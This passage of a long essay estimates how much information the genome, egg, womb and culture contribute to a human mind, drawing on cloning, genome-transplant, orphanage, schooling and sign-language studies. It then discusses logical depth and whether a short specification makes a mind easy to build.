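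Critics of the cap also imagine sending a human DNA sequence to aliens who have no cells. The aliens could not build a person from it, because they would not know what a ribosome or an egg is. This shows that the egg supplies some information, but not that it supplies much. The aliens would need the genetic code, for example, which assigns one of 20 amino acids or a stop signal to each of 64 triplets. The whole table takes 64 × log<sub>2</sub>21, or about 281 bits (35 bytes). Biologists have to vary the egg and the DNA separately to find out how much else the aliens would need.

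### Moving a nucleus into another species' egg

In nuclear transfer, a biologist replaces an egg's nucleus with the nucleus of another cell. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2005), in *Cytoplasmic Impact on Cross-Genus Cloned Fish Derived from Transgenic Common Carp*, put carp nuclei into goldfish eggs and obtained seven cloned fish. All of the fish's nuclear DNA came from carp. But the embryos formed as many somites, the blocks of tissue that give rise to vertebrae, as goldfish embryos do, and the fish had vertebra counts in the goldfish range. Science News' *Cytoplasm affects embryonic development* gives the goldfish range as 26 to 28, compared with 33 to 36 for carp.

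The egg can therefore change an animal's anatomy permanently, but specifying a vertebra count from 26 to 36 takes only about 3.5 bits. That information may itself have come from DNA, since a goldfish makes its eggs' proteins and RNA from goldfish genes. An ordinary carp egg forms under the control of carp genes, so someone with the carp genome might be able to work out the carp's vertebra count without separate information about the egg.

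Science News suggests that the goldfish's mitochondrial DNA caused the change. Sun and colleagues found that the carp's mitochondrial DNA gradually disappeared as the embryos developed, but they attribute the change to the egg's cytoplasm (everything in the egg outside the nucleus), not to the mitochondria specifically. If mitochondrial DNA is responsible, the information is still in DNA. Human mitochondrial DNA takes up only about four kilobytes, which are already included in the 764 megabytes.

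Frogs show a much larger effect. Narbonne, Simpson and Gurdon (2011), in *Deficient Induction Response in a Xenopus Nucleocytoplasmic Hybrid*, crossed *Xenopus laevis* and *Xenopus tropicalis* in both directions. Either way, the hybrid's nucleus had one set of chromosomes from each species. Of the 147 embryos from *laevis* eggs, 139 became normal swimming tadpoles, while all 41 from *tropicalis* eggs died at an early stage.

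The researchers also destroyed the DNA in *laevis* eggs with ultraviolet light and fertilized them with *tropicalis* sperm, so the embryos had only *tropicalis* nuclear DNA. None of the 101 embryos became a swimming tadpole, although the best of them had simple eyes and the beginnings of a head. A single set of chromosomes can't explain this, because most embryos with a single set from their own species did swim, though they were stunted. The egg could also read the foreign DNA, since the four genes that the researchers measured were active at normal levels. The embryos failed because their cells didn't respond properly to signals from neighbouring cells, and certain treatments partly restored the response.

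In mammals, *The Complexities of Interspecies Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (Pankammoon, Salinas and colleagues, 2025) lists births only from close relatives, such as a wolf nucleus in a dog's egg or a gaur nucleus in a cow's. Success falls steadily as the two animals become less closely related. *Effect of taxonomical distance and scriptaid on iSCNT embryo development in suidae* (Liu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the pig family, 27.8% of embryos reached the blastocyst stage, a hollow ball of cells that forms before implantation, when nucleus and egg came from the same species. The share was 12.4% when they came from different species and zero when they came from different subfamilies.

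According to *Nucleologenesis and embryonic genome activation are defective in interspecies cloned embryos*, monkey nuclei in cow eggs begin to divide normally but stop at the 8- or 16-cell stage, when the embryo should be switching on its own genes. Wang, Otu and colleagues (2011), in *Reprogrammed Transcriptome in Rhesus-Bovine Interspecies Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer Embryos*, found that cow eggs had switched on 2,007 genes in the monkey nuclei, but only a quarter of those reached the levels seen in ordinary monkey embryos.

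Even a small mismatch can kill an embryo, so these failures don't show that eggs hold a great deal of information about their species. Pankammoon and colleagues describe several mismatches between parts that DNA itself specifies. Mitochondria, for example, produce energy with proteins from both nuclear and mitochondrial genes, and the monkey and cow versions of one mitochondrial protein share only 75% of their amino acids. Raising the activity of a single gene allowed more embryos made from sheep nuclei and cow eggs to reach the blastocyst stage.

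An experiment with two species of small fish also suggests that some of the egg's influence is simple. *Cross-species cloning* (Sun, 2013) compared hybrids of zebrafish and Chinese rare minnow that had the same nuclear genes but came from eggs of different species. The two kinds of hybrid developed differently, and a screen found 24 genes whose activity differed between them. Reducing the activity of just one of these genes produced embryos like those from the other species' eggs.

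### Replacing a bacterium's genome

Bacteria divide quickly, so biologists can follow what happens to the original cell's contents over many generations. In *Creation of a Bacterial Cell Controlled by a Chemically Synthesized Genome* (2010), Gibson, Glass and colleagues started with the genome sequence of *Mycoplasma mycoides* in a computer file. They ordered 1,078 short pieces of DNA, joined them inside yeast cells and moved the finished genome into cells of a related species, *Mycoplasma capricolum*. The genome had 1,077,947 base pairs, or 269 kilobytes at two bits per base pair.

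The resulting cells grew, divided and had the traits the researchers expected of *M. mycoides*. One line they sequenced contained no *M. capricolum* DNA. At first, such a cell still has the old species' proteins and membrane, but after 30 rounds of division it has a billion descendants, each with about a billionth of the original material on average. The new genome has controlled how nearly everything else in them was made. Any differences between the recipient's cytoplasm and the donor's did not keep the cells from becoming *M. mycoides*.

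One version of the synthetic genome produced no living cells because it lacked a single base pair in a gene that the cell needs to copy its chromosome. This is another reason not to infer from a failed transfer how much information was missing.

The experiment provides less evidence about what the two species have in common. If both kinds of cell contained some structure that DNA cannot rebuild, it would already have been in place when the new genome arrived. Whole-genome transplantation also works only among a small group of mycoplasmas. *Cross-species microbial genome transfer* lists several causes, including long DNA molecules that break during handling, enzymes that cut foreign DNA and the evolutionary distance between species. The limit may therefore be partly technical.

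In *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes*, Seidel, Assad-Garcia and colleagues (2026) killed the recipient cells with a chemical that binds the two strands of their DNA together. Cells that then received a synthetic genome came back to life. The recipient cell's own genome therefore doesn't have to be working when the new one arrives, but the rest of the cell's machinery does, and that machinery came from a natural cell.

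### Chemical marks on DNA

A cell can attach small chemical groups called methyl groups to its DNA, which changes how the cell uses the sequence without changing the letters. Gibson and colleagues' early transplants failed because the DNA lacked these marks. *M. mycoides* normally marks its DNA, which protects it from an enzyme in *M. capricolum* that cuts unmarked DNA, but yeast does not add the marks. The researchers solved the problem by either adding the marks with enzymes or disabling the enzyme that cuts. Although the marks had been essential, a short rule for where to put them was enough to specify them.

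In people, most methyl groups on DNA are at places where a C comes before a G. One copy of the genome has roughly 28 million of these sites, so recording whether each is marked would take 3.5 megabytes. But embryos remove most of the marks they inherit and add new ones as they develop, so parents pass on far less information this way.

Some of the marks that survive are vital. In 1984 James McGrath and Davor Solter, and independently Azim Surani and colleagues, made mouse embryos whose two sets of chromosomes came either both from mothers or both from fathers. The embryos died despite having the full amount of DNA, because certain genes carry different marks depending on which parent they come from. If there are 200 such genes, identifying each takes about 14 bits and recording which parent's copy is active takes one more, for a total of about 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes. This information may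 not need to be counted separately from the genome, since parents add the marks anew in each generation using enzymes that their genomes encode.

In 2004 Tomohiro Kono and colleagues raised a mouse with two mothers. One set of its chromosomes came from an immature egg that did not yet have its maternal marks. Those chromosomes also lacked a stretch of DNA that controls two of the affected genes. Very few of the embryos survived, but the success suggests that a small number of marks caused much of the original failure.

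Conditions in the womb can also leave lasting marks. Bastiaan Heijmans and colleagues (2008) found that, six decades later, people conceived during the Dutch famine of 1944–45 had fewer methyl groups near a growth gene than their siblings did. Recording whether the mother was starving takes one bit, or a few more if the severity and timing matter. A description of a typical person would just assume an adequately fed mother.

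### What the womb adds

Swapping one part at a time can also test what the womb supplies. In 1987 P. M. Summers and colleagues reported that domestic mares had given birth to zebra foals after receiving zebra embryos. The foals needed a womb, but a horse's was enough, so the womb can't have made them zebras.

A mother can strongly affect her offspring's size at birth. In 1938 Arthur Walton and John Hammond crossed Shire horses, which are very large, with Shetland ponies. The foals had similar genes whichever breed the mother was, but at birth they were about as big as purebred foals of her breed. The mother supplied both the egg and the womb, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible. In either case, specifying size to within one part in a thousand takes only ten bits.

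Hormones could carry more information. Suppose that the levels of ten hormones mattered in every hour of a 38-week pregnancy, that each level took five bits to record, and that the levels in one hour did not help predict those in the next. The full record would take 40 kilobytes. Real levels mostly rise and fall smoothly, so a much shorter description would do. The mother's body, which produces the hormones, also grew from a human genome, so the first term of the sum may already include much of the information that determines their schedule.

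The womb therefore seems to contribute little to a newborn's innate design, though none of these experiments measured brains in detail. Most of the uncertainty is about how much the egg contributes.

### The dispute over c

Defenders and critics of the cap can both accept the invariance theorem. They disagree about the size of its constant c, which here is the length of a program that lets an ordinary computer imitate the egg and its surroundings.

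Some of the disagreement is about what to count. The program has to work with any genome, so it must include the sequences of the egg's proteins, which someone who already has the human genome can look up there. A critic's figure for the information needed to describe the egg by itself may therefore not contradict a defender's lower figure for the information the egg adds to the genome.

Both costs depend heavily on how much detail matters:

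| What the description records | Basis | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts of the egg's chemicals | Smith's 33,000 chemicals, at five bits each | 21 kilobytes |
| Sequences of the egg's proteins | 10,000 proteins, at 1,297 bits each | 1.6 megabytes |
| Arrangement of every atom | 10<sup>17</sup> atoms, at one bit each | 12.5 petabytes |

The largest figure can't be right for a typical egg. A protein that drifts freely can cross a human egg in a few minutes, and an egg waits in the ovary for years, so development can't depend on where each drifting molecule is. It can depend only on features that persist despite this movement, such as overall amounts, membranes and the positions of molecules that are held in place.

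Defenders say that most of these features follow from the genome. Biologists have rebuilt parts of the reading machinery from separate ingredients. In 1968 Peter Traub and Masayasu Nomura took apart the smaller half of a bacterial ribosome, mixed its RNA and proteins in a test tube, and got a working half-ribosome. In 2001 Yoshihiro Shimizu and colleagues mixed ribosomes with about 30 purified proteins and other ingredients, and the mixture made new proteins from genetic instructions. Both experiments needed only the right ingredients in roughly the right amounts, without an existing structure to copy.

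Critics answer that no one has obtained an egg this way. Every egg comes from an earlier cell, in a line that goes back billions of years, and some structures grow only by extending existing ones. The biologist Thomas Cavalier-Smith made this point about membranes. A cell uses proteins already in a membrane to insert new ones, so a genome without any membranes could not produce the first membrane.

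The clearest evidence that cells can inherit structure without DNA comes from *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism covered in rows of tiny hairs. In 1965 Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn described cells in which some of the rows faced the wrong way. The cells' descendants had normal genes but kept the reversed rows for hundreds of generations, because new hairs line up with their neighbours. No one could have predicted from the DNA sequence alone which way the rows would face. But if a cell has 70 rows and each can face either way, recording the arrangement takes only 70 bits.

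This example suggests measuring what the egg adds by how many different eggs would work with the same genome. A human genome works with an egg that leads, a generation later, to more eggs of the same kind. With unlimited computing time, a program could search through possible eggs for one that reproduces itself with the given genome. If there were only one, the search instructions would be enough to specify it. If there were n equally likely eggs, picking out the right one would take about log<sub>2</sub>n more bits. A million eggs would add about 20 bits, and adding a megabyte would require 2<sup>8,000,000</sup> of them. Nobody knows the number for a human genome, but it would have to be far larger still for critics to be right that the egg adds gigabytes.

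Because cells share ancestry, human and mouse eggs may hold the same extra information. If so, that information can't explain why a person is more intelligent than a mouse, and a comparison between the two species can leave it out. This is only limited help to defenders of the argument from genome size, because someone who wants to specify a human brain on a computer has no egg to supply the shared information and must include it in the description.

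Such a person also has to supply the chemistry. The basic equations for atoms and electrons fit on a page, so they add little to the shortest description, but solving them for a whole embryo is far beyond any computer. Faster methods take more space. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, relies on about 93 million learned numbers, which take up 372 megabytes at four bytes each. That is nearly half the raw size of the genome, and predicting protein shapes is only one part of the job. A critic who requires a program that runs in a reasonable time will therefore get a much larger c than a defender who asks only about length.

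### Experiments that could narrow the dispute

Breeding cloned fish like those of Sun and colleagues could show how much of an egg's influence lasts without DNA to maintain it. The clones' own eggs would form under the control of carp genes. If the offspring had carp vertebra counts, that would show that the original goldfish egg had only passed on the effects of goldfish genes. If the goldfish count persisted for many generations, something other than nuclear DNA would have to be copying it, and the mitochondria would be the first thing to check.

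Mouse breeders already do something similar. They mate females of one strain with males of another, mate the daughters with males of the second strain, and repeat this for at least ten generations. The resulting mice get almost all their nuclear DNA from the second strain but descend from the first strain's eggs. A careful comparison of their brains with those of ordinary mice from the second strain would show how much the line of eggs contributes, but only where the two lines of eggs differ.

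To measure what all cells share, researchers would have to describe a cell completely enough to simulate or build it. Jonathan Karr and colleagues (2012) made a start with *Mycoplasma genitalium*, whose genome of about 580,000 base pairs takes up 145 kilobytes. Their computer model covers the known functions of all its genes and uses more than 1,900 measured quantities, such as reaction rates. At 20 bits each, 1,900 numbers take up less than five kilobytes. The full model is much larger because it also includes the program's code and a description of what each gene does, which in principle follows from the sequence and chemistry. If a later model could derive the genes' functions, the length of its remaining code and data would give an upper limit on c for that bacterium. A human egg would need a longer description, but researchers could then see how quickly the length grows from bacteria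 to yeast to animal cells.

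## What culture adds to a mind

A human genome in a human egg and womb produces a newborn who can't talk, count or cook. Much of what the child lacks will come from other people. *Trust and Cooperation* quotes Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's definition of culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals get from others of their species, for example through teaching or imitation. Culture belongs to the experience term in the sum of contributions to a mind. But people also made culture, so it is unclear whether a description that already includes people must also include culture.

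### The case for a second inheritance

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd and the psychologist Michael Tomasello argue that much of what we call human intelligence is inherited through other people. *Through Time and Across Traits* summarizes one version, the cultural-niche hypothesis, in which the key human adaptation is the ability to learn accurately from others. This ability lets a population build up local knowledge that nobody could invent alone.

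Henrich's example is bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains that long soaking and toasting make it edible. Small amounts of leftover cyanide do serious harm over time, but nobody can taste them. A cook who trusted her own judgement might therefore skip the tedious steps, while one who copied her elders would be safe. The same paper argues that people of fairly modest intelligence, inventing and selecting ideas over many generations, can produce things that no single genius could. Even the paper clip and dinner fork developed through a series of worse versions.

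A group can also lose such knowledge while its genes stay the same. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) describe how an epidemic in the 1820s killed many older members of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They went without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island taught them again. The survivors knew that kayaks existed and had good reason to want them, but they didn't reinvent them.

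Much the same genome produced foragers without numerals and, later, mathematicians. Human genes changed somewhat over that time, so changes within a few generations are better evidence of what culture adds. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* reports that most languages of the Pano family in Amazonia have well-established number words only for one and two. As contact and trade have increased, their speakers have borrowed Spanish numerals and made up expressions of their own, far too quickly for genetic change to explain.

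### The same tests for children and apes

If people are simply cleverer than apes, young children should do better than apes at every kind of task. If people are specialized for learning from others, young children should be ahead mainly in social skills, and only later in the rest. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, a paper Tomasello co-wrote, tested these predictions. They gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The table gives the share of correct responses:

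| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

In the social-learning task, an adult showed how to solve a simple problem whose solution was not obvious. The children usually copied the solution, and the apes rarely did. In physical reasoning, children and chimpanzees did equally well overall, although each group did better on some tasks.

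This is good evidence that the difference between two-year-olds and apes isn't uniform. It is weaker evidence that the social advantage is innate, because the children had been talking for about a year and had spent their whole lives in human families. The apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, but not as members of a household. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that the children did better on several tasks about hidden physical causes, such as working out from a rattle which cup held a reward. The human advantage may therefore be a general ability to reason about hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

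The tie in physical reasoning may also be weak evidence that the two minds are similar. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons. The monkeys scored much like apes despite their far smaller brains. Either monkeys and apes reason about objects equally well, or the tests miss some of the differences.

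If Herrmann and colleagues are right, the genetic change behind human intelligence could be small. Better social learning might take only a few kilobytes of DNA to specify, in line with Smith's estimate for the step from ape to human, but it would let each child learn what earlier generations had worked out. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills. Nobody could test this directly, but children in Romania's orphanages came closer to those conditions than most.

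### Children in institutions

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began with 187 young children living in six Romanian institutions. The researchers excluded 51 for medical reasons and assigned the other 136 at random by drawing their numbers from a hat (Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues, 2007, *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children*). Half moved at an average age of 21 months to foster families recruited by the project, and half stayed in institutional care. Because the assignment was random, the children's genes can't explain a systematic difference between the two groups. The researchers also followed children who lived with their own families in Bucharest.

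Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested 95 of the original 136 again at 18. The average scores, on a scale where 100 is typical, were:

| Group | 42 months | 54 months | 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to institutional care | 77.1 | 73.3 | 64.7 |
| Assigned to foster care | 85.7 | 81.0 | 73.5 |
| Never in an institution | 103.4 | 109.3 | 94.8 |

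The psychologists used a different test at each age, so changes along a row mean less than differences within a column. Foster care raised scores by about 8 or 9 points each time. The true benefit of a family is probably larger, because by 54 months only 20 of the 68 children assigned to institutions still lived in one, and the researchers still counted the rest in the institutional group.

Children who joined their foster families earlier tended to do better:

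| Age at placement | Children tested at 42 months | Score at 42 months | Score at 54 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 months | 14 | 94.4 | 84.8 |
| 18 to 24 months | 16 | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| 24 to 30 months | 22 | 80.1 | 78.1 |
| Over 30 months | 9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |

These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the age of placement at random. By age 18 the pattern had weakened, and age at placement accounted for only 6% of the variation in scores. Even the fostered children remained about 20 points behind those who had never been in an institution. Some of that gap may come from nutrition or care before birth, since children did not enter institutions at random.

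The trial shows that normal intelligence depends on how other people treat a child, but not how much information those people supply. The institutions lacked conversation, play and affection all at once, and Humphreys and colleagues found that the quality of caregiving and the security of the child's attachment to a caregiver accounted for much of the benefit. Almost any responsive family can provide those, so, like the open eyes of Hubel and Wiesel's kittens, they can matter greatly yet take few bits to specify.

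### A year of school

School teaches specific content, so it is closer to what defenders of cultural inheritance have in mind. People who score higher on intelligence tests also stay in school longer, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets covering 615,812 people, all from studies that tried to separate the two. They estimated the effect of one extra year of education for each kind of study:

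- Some studies compared people who had similar test scores when young but went on to different amounts of education. The gain was 1.2 IQ points.
- Others used changes in the law that kept some pupils in school longer. The gain was 2.1 points.
- A third group compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school. The gain was 5.2 points.

Changes in schooling laws provide the most convincing evidence that schooling's effect on test scores lasts. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, starting at different times in different districts. Among more than 100,000 men who took a military service test at 19, each extra year of schooling added about 3.7 points.

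The smallest estimate may still be too high. An early test measures ability imperfectly, so among children with equal scores, those who later go to university were probably abler to begin with. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* finds that the apparent benefit of higher education shrinks after correcting for this. The largest estimate comes from children of about ten, and it was higher for subjects taught in school (6.2 points) than for other tests (3.8 points). None of the studies behind it followed the children into adulthood. We also cannot multiply any of these estimates by twelve to get the effect of a whole education, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains add up from year to year.

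Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, compared the effects of schooling and genetic differences on the test scores of 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. Two years of school had a larger effect than differences in a genetic score based on many variants, and children with high and low genetic scores gained equally from school. The comparison covers only the small part of the genome that varies between people, so it doesn't show whether the DNA that people share matters more than school. IQ points also can't be converted into bits.

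### Counting without number words

Number words allow a more direct test, because we can say almost exactly what culture supplies. English needs about thirty words and a few rules to name every whole number below a billion. At 50 bits per word, the words take up under 200 bytes.

The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, get by without words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank, Daniel Everett, Evelina Fedorenko and Edward Gibson reported that the Pirahã word earlier researchers had translated as "one" could also describe several objects, so it probably means something like "few". They also laid out between four and ten spools of thread and asked 14 adults to put down the same number of balloons. The participants were almost perfect when they could line the balloons up with the spools. When the researchers hid the spools, or dropped them one at a time into an opaque cup, the participants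 made more mistakes as the numbers grew.

The Pirahã can tell when two visible sets match exactly, but have trouble keeping an exact number in mind. Frank and colleagues call number words a "cognitive technology" for remembering exact numbers. In a 2012 experiment, they asked English speakers to do similar tasks while repeating speech aloud, which stopped them from counting silently. The English speakers made the same kind of errors, which is strong evidence that the difference lies in the use of words and not in the participants' brains.

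*Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports that among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, how high a person can count limits how well they match quantities, even in tasks that don't require words. But it also cites a study of Aboriginal children in northern Australia whose languages have no words for high exact numbers. These children did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne by using the positions of objects in space, so number words are a good tool for exact quantity but not the only one.

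Researchers can also underestimate a language's number system. Earlier accounts said that speakers of Awetý, another Amazonian language, could count only to five or ten. But da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues found a shared system that goes up to twenty (*Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, 2026).

The genome seems to supply a rough sense of quantity and the ability to match sets, and culture turns these into arithmetic. Culture's contribution can require very few bytes to describe and still take a population a very long time to discover.

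### A language without a model

Children can also create part of a culture themselves. Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. According to *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages*, a school in Managua opened in 1974 with 25 deaf students, and by 1983 it and a vocational school had more than 400. The teachers taught lip-reading in Spanish. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* describes how the children signed to each other on the school bus and in the playground, and gradually settled on a common language that no adult had taught them.

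Most of the children had arrived with home sign, the gestures that a deaf child develops with a hearing family. Home sign already has some structure. In 1998 Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared deaf children in the United States and Taiwan and found that the children's gestures were more like each other's than like their own mothers'. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* follows a Nicaraguan boy from age seven to twelve. He rarely attended school and had learned almost none of the new sign language, but he used different handshapes depending on whether someone was causing the event he described.

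A child can invent only so much alone. A signer describing a ball rolling down a hill can use one sign for the rolling and another for the direction, and reuse each in other sentences. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports that home signers in Turkey expressed both at once in about half of their descriptions of such events, and usually gave only the direction in the rest. In 2004 Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek found that the first group of Nicaraguan signers also tended to express both at once, while those who entered the school later usually separated them.

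Other parts of the grammar show the same progression. Signers today furrow their brows when asking questions with words like "who" or "where". *From Seed to System* traces this to a gesture that hearing Nicaraguans also make, and finds that it became the dominant way to mark these questions only with the second group of signers. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* describes how signers moved from naming each character in a story towards assigning each one a location in space.

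This took a community partly because a home signer never watches two other people use the system. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* points out that hearing relatives use a home signer's gestures with the home signer but never with each other. At the school, every child had to understand many others as well as be understood. Younger children then learned the resulting system as their first language and made its patterns more regular than those they had seen.

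The same paper finds that adults who have only home sign have trouble understanding that another person can believe something false, even though they have watched other people all their lives. A shared language thus seems to help people reason about things other than language.

The deaf children in Nicaragua who created a sign language are the best evidence that children can create culture as well as receive it. The genome must supply a strong tendency to communicate and to organize signs into a system, since children with no language to copy do both, but it doesn't supply the signs themselves. The Nicaraguan children still had some exposure to culture, since they saw hearing people gesture, lived among tools and customs, and met at a school that adults had built.

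### Whether culture must be counted separately

The people who made the first cultures had only their genomes and their surroundings to work with. If a description of a mind already includes both, adding culture may seem to require almost no more information. The example of the Nicaraguan children supports this, because anyone who could simulate one such child could simulate 400 and let them meet, and the number 400 takes only nine bits to write.

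We can extend this to a whole history. Suppose someone has a description of the human genome and egg, the laws of physics and a natural landscape, and simulates a population until it produces a culture of the kind they want:

K(some culture | genome, egg, landscape, laws) ≤ K(population size and length of history) + log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) + c

Here p is the share of simulated histories that succeed, and c is the short program that sets up the simulation and picks out the result. Writing down a population of 10,000 and a duration of 100,000 years takes 31 bits, and singling out a one-in-a-million history takes another 20.

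Nobody knows p. People invented writing separately at least three times, in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, which suggests that such an invention isn't extremely rare. But all three societies already had farming and cities, and their distant ancestors had shared tools and fire. The Polar Inuit show that a small group may not recover even a familiar invention in forty years. People can therefore rediscover culture only if there are enough of them and they have enough time, and a description that leaves culture out has to provide both.

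Describing the landscape takes more information. A culture holds knowledge about particular plants, animals and places, and nobody could deduce from the human genome that manioc is poisonous. A simulation that derived this fact would need a description of manioc, whose genome has about 750 million base pairs, or nearly 190 megabytes at two bits each, while the warning itself fits in a sentence. For knowledge about the outside world, including the culture directly can take much less information than including everything people learned it from.

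If we leave out culture because people made it, we could equally leave out the genome because evolution made it, and start the simulation with the early Earth. Description length ignores computing time, so both omissions are legitimate, but the genome's 764 megabytes are then no longer a natural starting point. Anyone who counts the genome as it is today should count culture in the same way, or explain why only one of these products of history is left out.

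How many bytes culture adds depends on what we count. Ten million books of a million characters each, at about one bit per character, come to 1.25 terabytes, not counting anything unwritten. No one person knows all of it. Landauer's estimate of a lifetime's memory is 125 megabytes, a ten-thousandth as much, and it includes things people learn on their own. A child needs even less to become a competent member of some society. One language takes about 1.6 megabytes by Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate, and a system of number words takes a few hundred bytes.

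Culture adds almost nothing to a newborn's innate design beyond what a fetus hears in the womb, but it may have influenced the genome in the past. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) found that Sumatran orangutans in zoos solved problems better than Bornean ones. Sumatrans are more sociable in the wild, and the researchers suggest that having more chances to learn from others led to selection for better learning in general. If something similar happened to our ancestors, its effects are already in the DNA, so we shouldn't count them again as part of what culture adds.

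A typical adult needs some culture, but not any particular one. An adult also has to use the same words as other people. If the description generates a whole simulated community, its members only have to agree with each other, as the children in Managua did. If no such simulation is shorter than a record of what an ordinary adult has learned, the description can include that record instead. On Landauer's figure, the record would add less than a fifth to the raw size of the genome, not counting practical skills.

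A description of a particular person has to include her own culture. If she speaks English, simulating the development of some workable language isn't enough, because English words depend on thousands of years of accidents. The description has to include those words, along with what she remembers her parents, teachers and friends telling her.

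## Whether a short specification makes a mind easy to build

People who measure the information in the genome usually want to draw a conclusion about how hard it would be to engineer a mind. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil put the genome's useful information at 23 million bytes and noted that this is less than Microsoft Word. He later gave an estimate of a million lines of code, and Carmack has given one of tens of thousands. A software company could manage a project of either size.

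Something with a short description can still be hard to build. Somebody has to find the description and a computer has to carry it out, and either job can be enormous.

### Logical depth

Chess endgame tables show that something with a short description can take a long time to compute. In 2018 Bojun Guo finished computing tables that give the outcome, under perfect play, of every position with up to seven pieces. They cover more than 400 trillion positions and take up about 18 terabytes. A program to regenerate them would probably fit in less than a megabyte, because it needs only the rules of chess and a method for working backwards from checkmate. Running it would take months on a powerful computer, while looking up a position in the finished tables takes a fraction of a second.

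The physicist Charles Bennett defines an object's logical depth as the computing time needed to produce it from its shortest description. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012) gives his reasoning. If the shortest program is the most plausible explanation of an object, that program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. A slightly longer program may run much faster, so Bennett's full definition has two parameters. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it within d steps could be compressed by at least s bits.

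A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a short program can print it quickly. A record of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest description is little more than the record itself. Deep objects have regularities that take a long time to work out. Bennett (1994) distinguishes depth from the ability to compute anything, which even an idle computer has.

Brains seem to involve the same trade-off as the chess tables. Zador's explicit list of connections would fill 460 terabytes, but a computer could use it directly. A description based on the genome could be far shorter, but the computer would have to simulate an embryo, including the chemistry that molecules carry out themselves in a real one.

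Even someone who started with a working infant brain would have to run it for years. In a 2020 report, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second is enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. At that rate, running the brain for 20 years would take about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

### Finding the right 25 megabytes

Suppose the innate design fits in 25 megabytes, or 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits, as in Yudkowsky's withdrawn argument. There are 2<sup>200,000,000</sup> possible files of that size, a number with about 60 million digits. If each of Baum's 10<sup>35</sup> creatures had tested one random file, evolution would have tested about 2<sup>116</sup> of them, enough to find one particular string of 14 bytes.

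Evolution obviously didn't search that way. If a lock has 200 million switches and opens only when every switch is right, with no other feedback, nobody will ever open it. If it also clicks each time someone moves a switch to the correct position, anyone can open it in at most 400 million moves, because each switch takes one move, or two if it was already correct and has to be moved back. The correct setting takes 25 megabytes to write down in both cases, so we can't tell from its length alone how hard it is to find.

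The number of files that work also matters. If a fraction f of all files work, a random search needs about 1/f tries, however long the files are. For example, there are about 10<sup>104</sup> chains of 80 amino acids, but by Keefe and Szostak's figure, a random search needs only about 10<sup>11</sup> tries to find one that binds ATP.

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a general search that combines length and computing time. It runs all programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. If a program of n bits solves a problem in t steps, and the solution is easy to check, the search needs about

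2<sup>n</sup> × t steps

A blind search that runs every n-bit program for t steps takes 2<sup>n</sup> × t steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is n + log<sub>2</sub>t. For a 25-megabyte program that runs for 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> steps, the logarithm is about 200,000,000 + 79, so the 20 years of growing up add almost nothing to the exponent. Engineers avoid such a long search by using theory and partial successes, and each trial in gradient descent provides information about how to change every parameter.

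Evolution found a design for human intelligence, so there must have been a path of workable intermediate steps. But evolution's success is weaker evidence than it seems that such a design is easy to find. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that even if intelligence almost never evolves, everyone who asks how often it evolves will live on a planet where it did.

### Designs too compact to invent

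The essay *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* argues that extreme compression makes organisms harder to invent. Its main example is *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium that needs oxygen. An engineer might put oxygen sensors all over the cell, compare their readings and switch on propellers on one side. The bacterium instead twists as it grows. When food runs short, the cells form long chains that tangle together and cannot turn freely, so further growth pushes parts of them outwards like tentacles. The tentacles that reach more oxygen grow faster, and the colony spreads in that direction.

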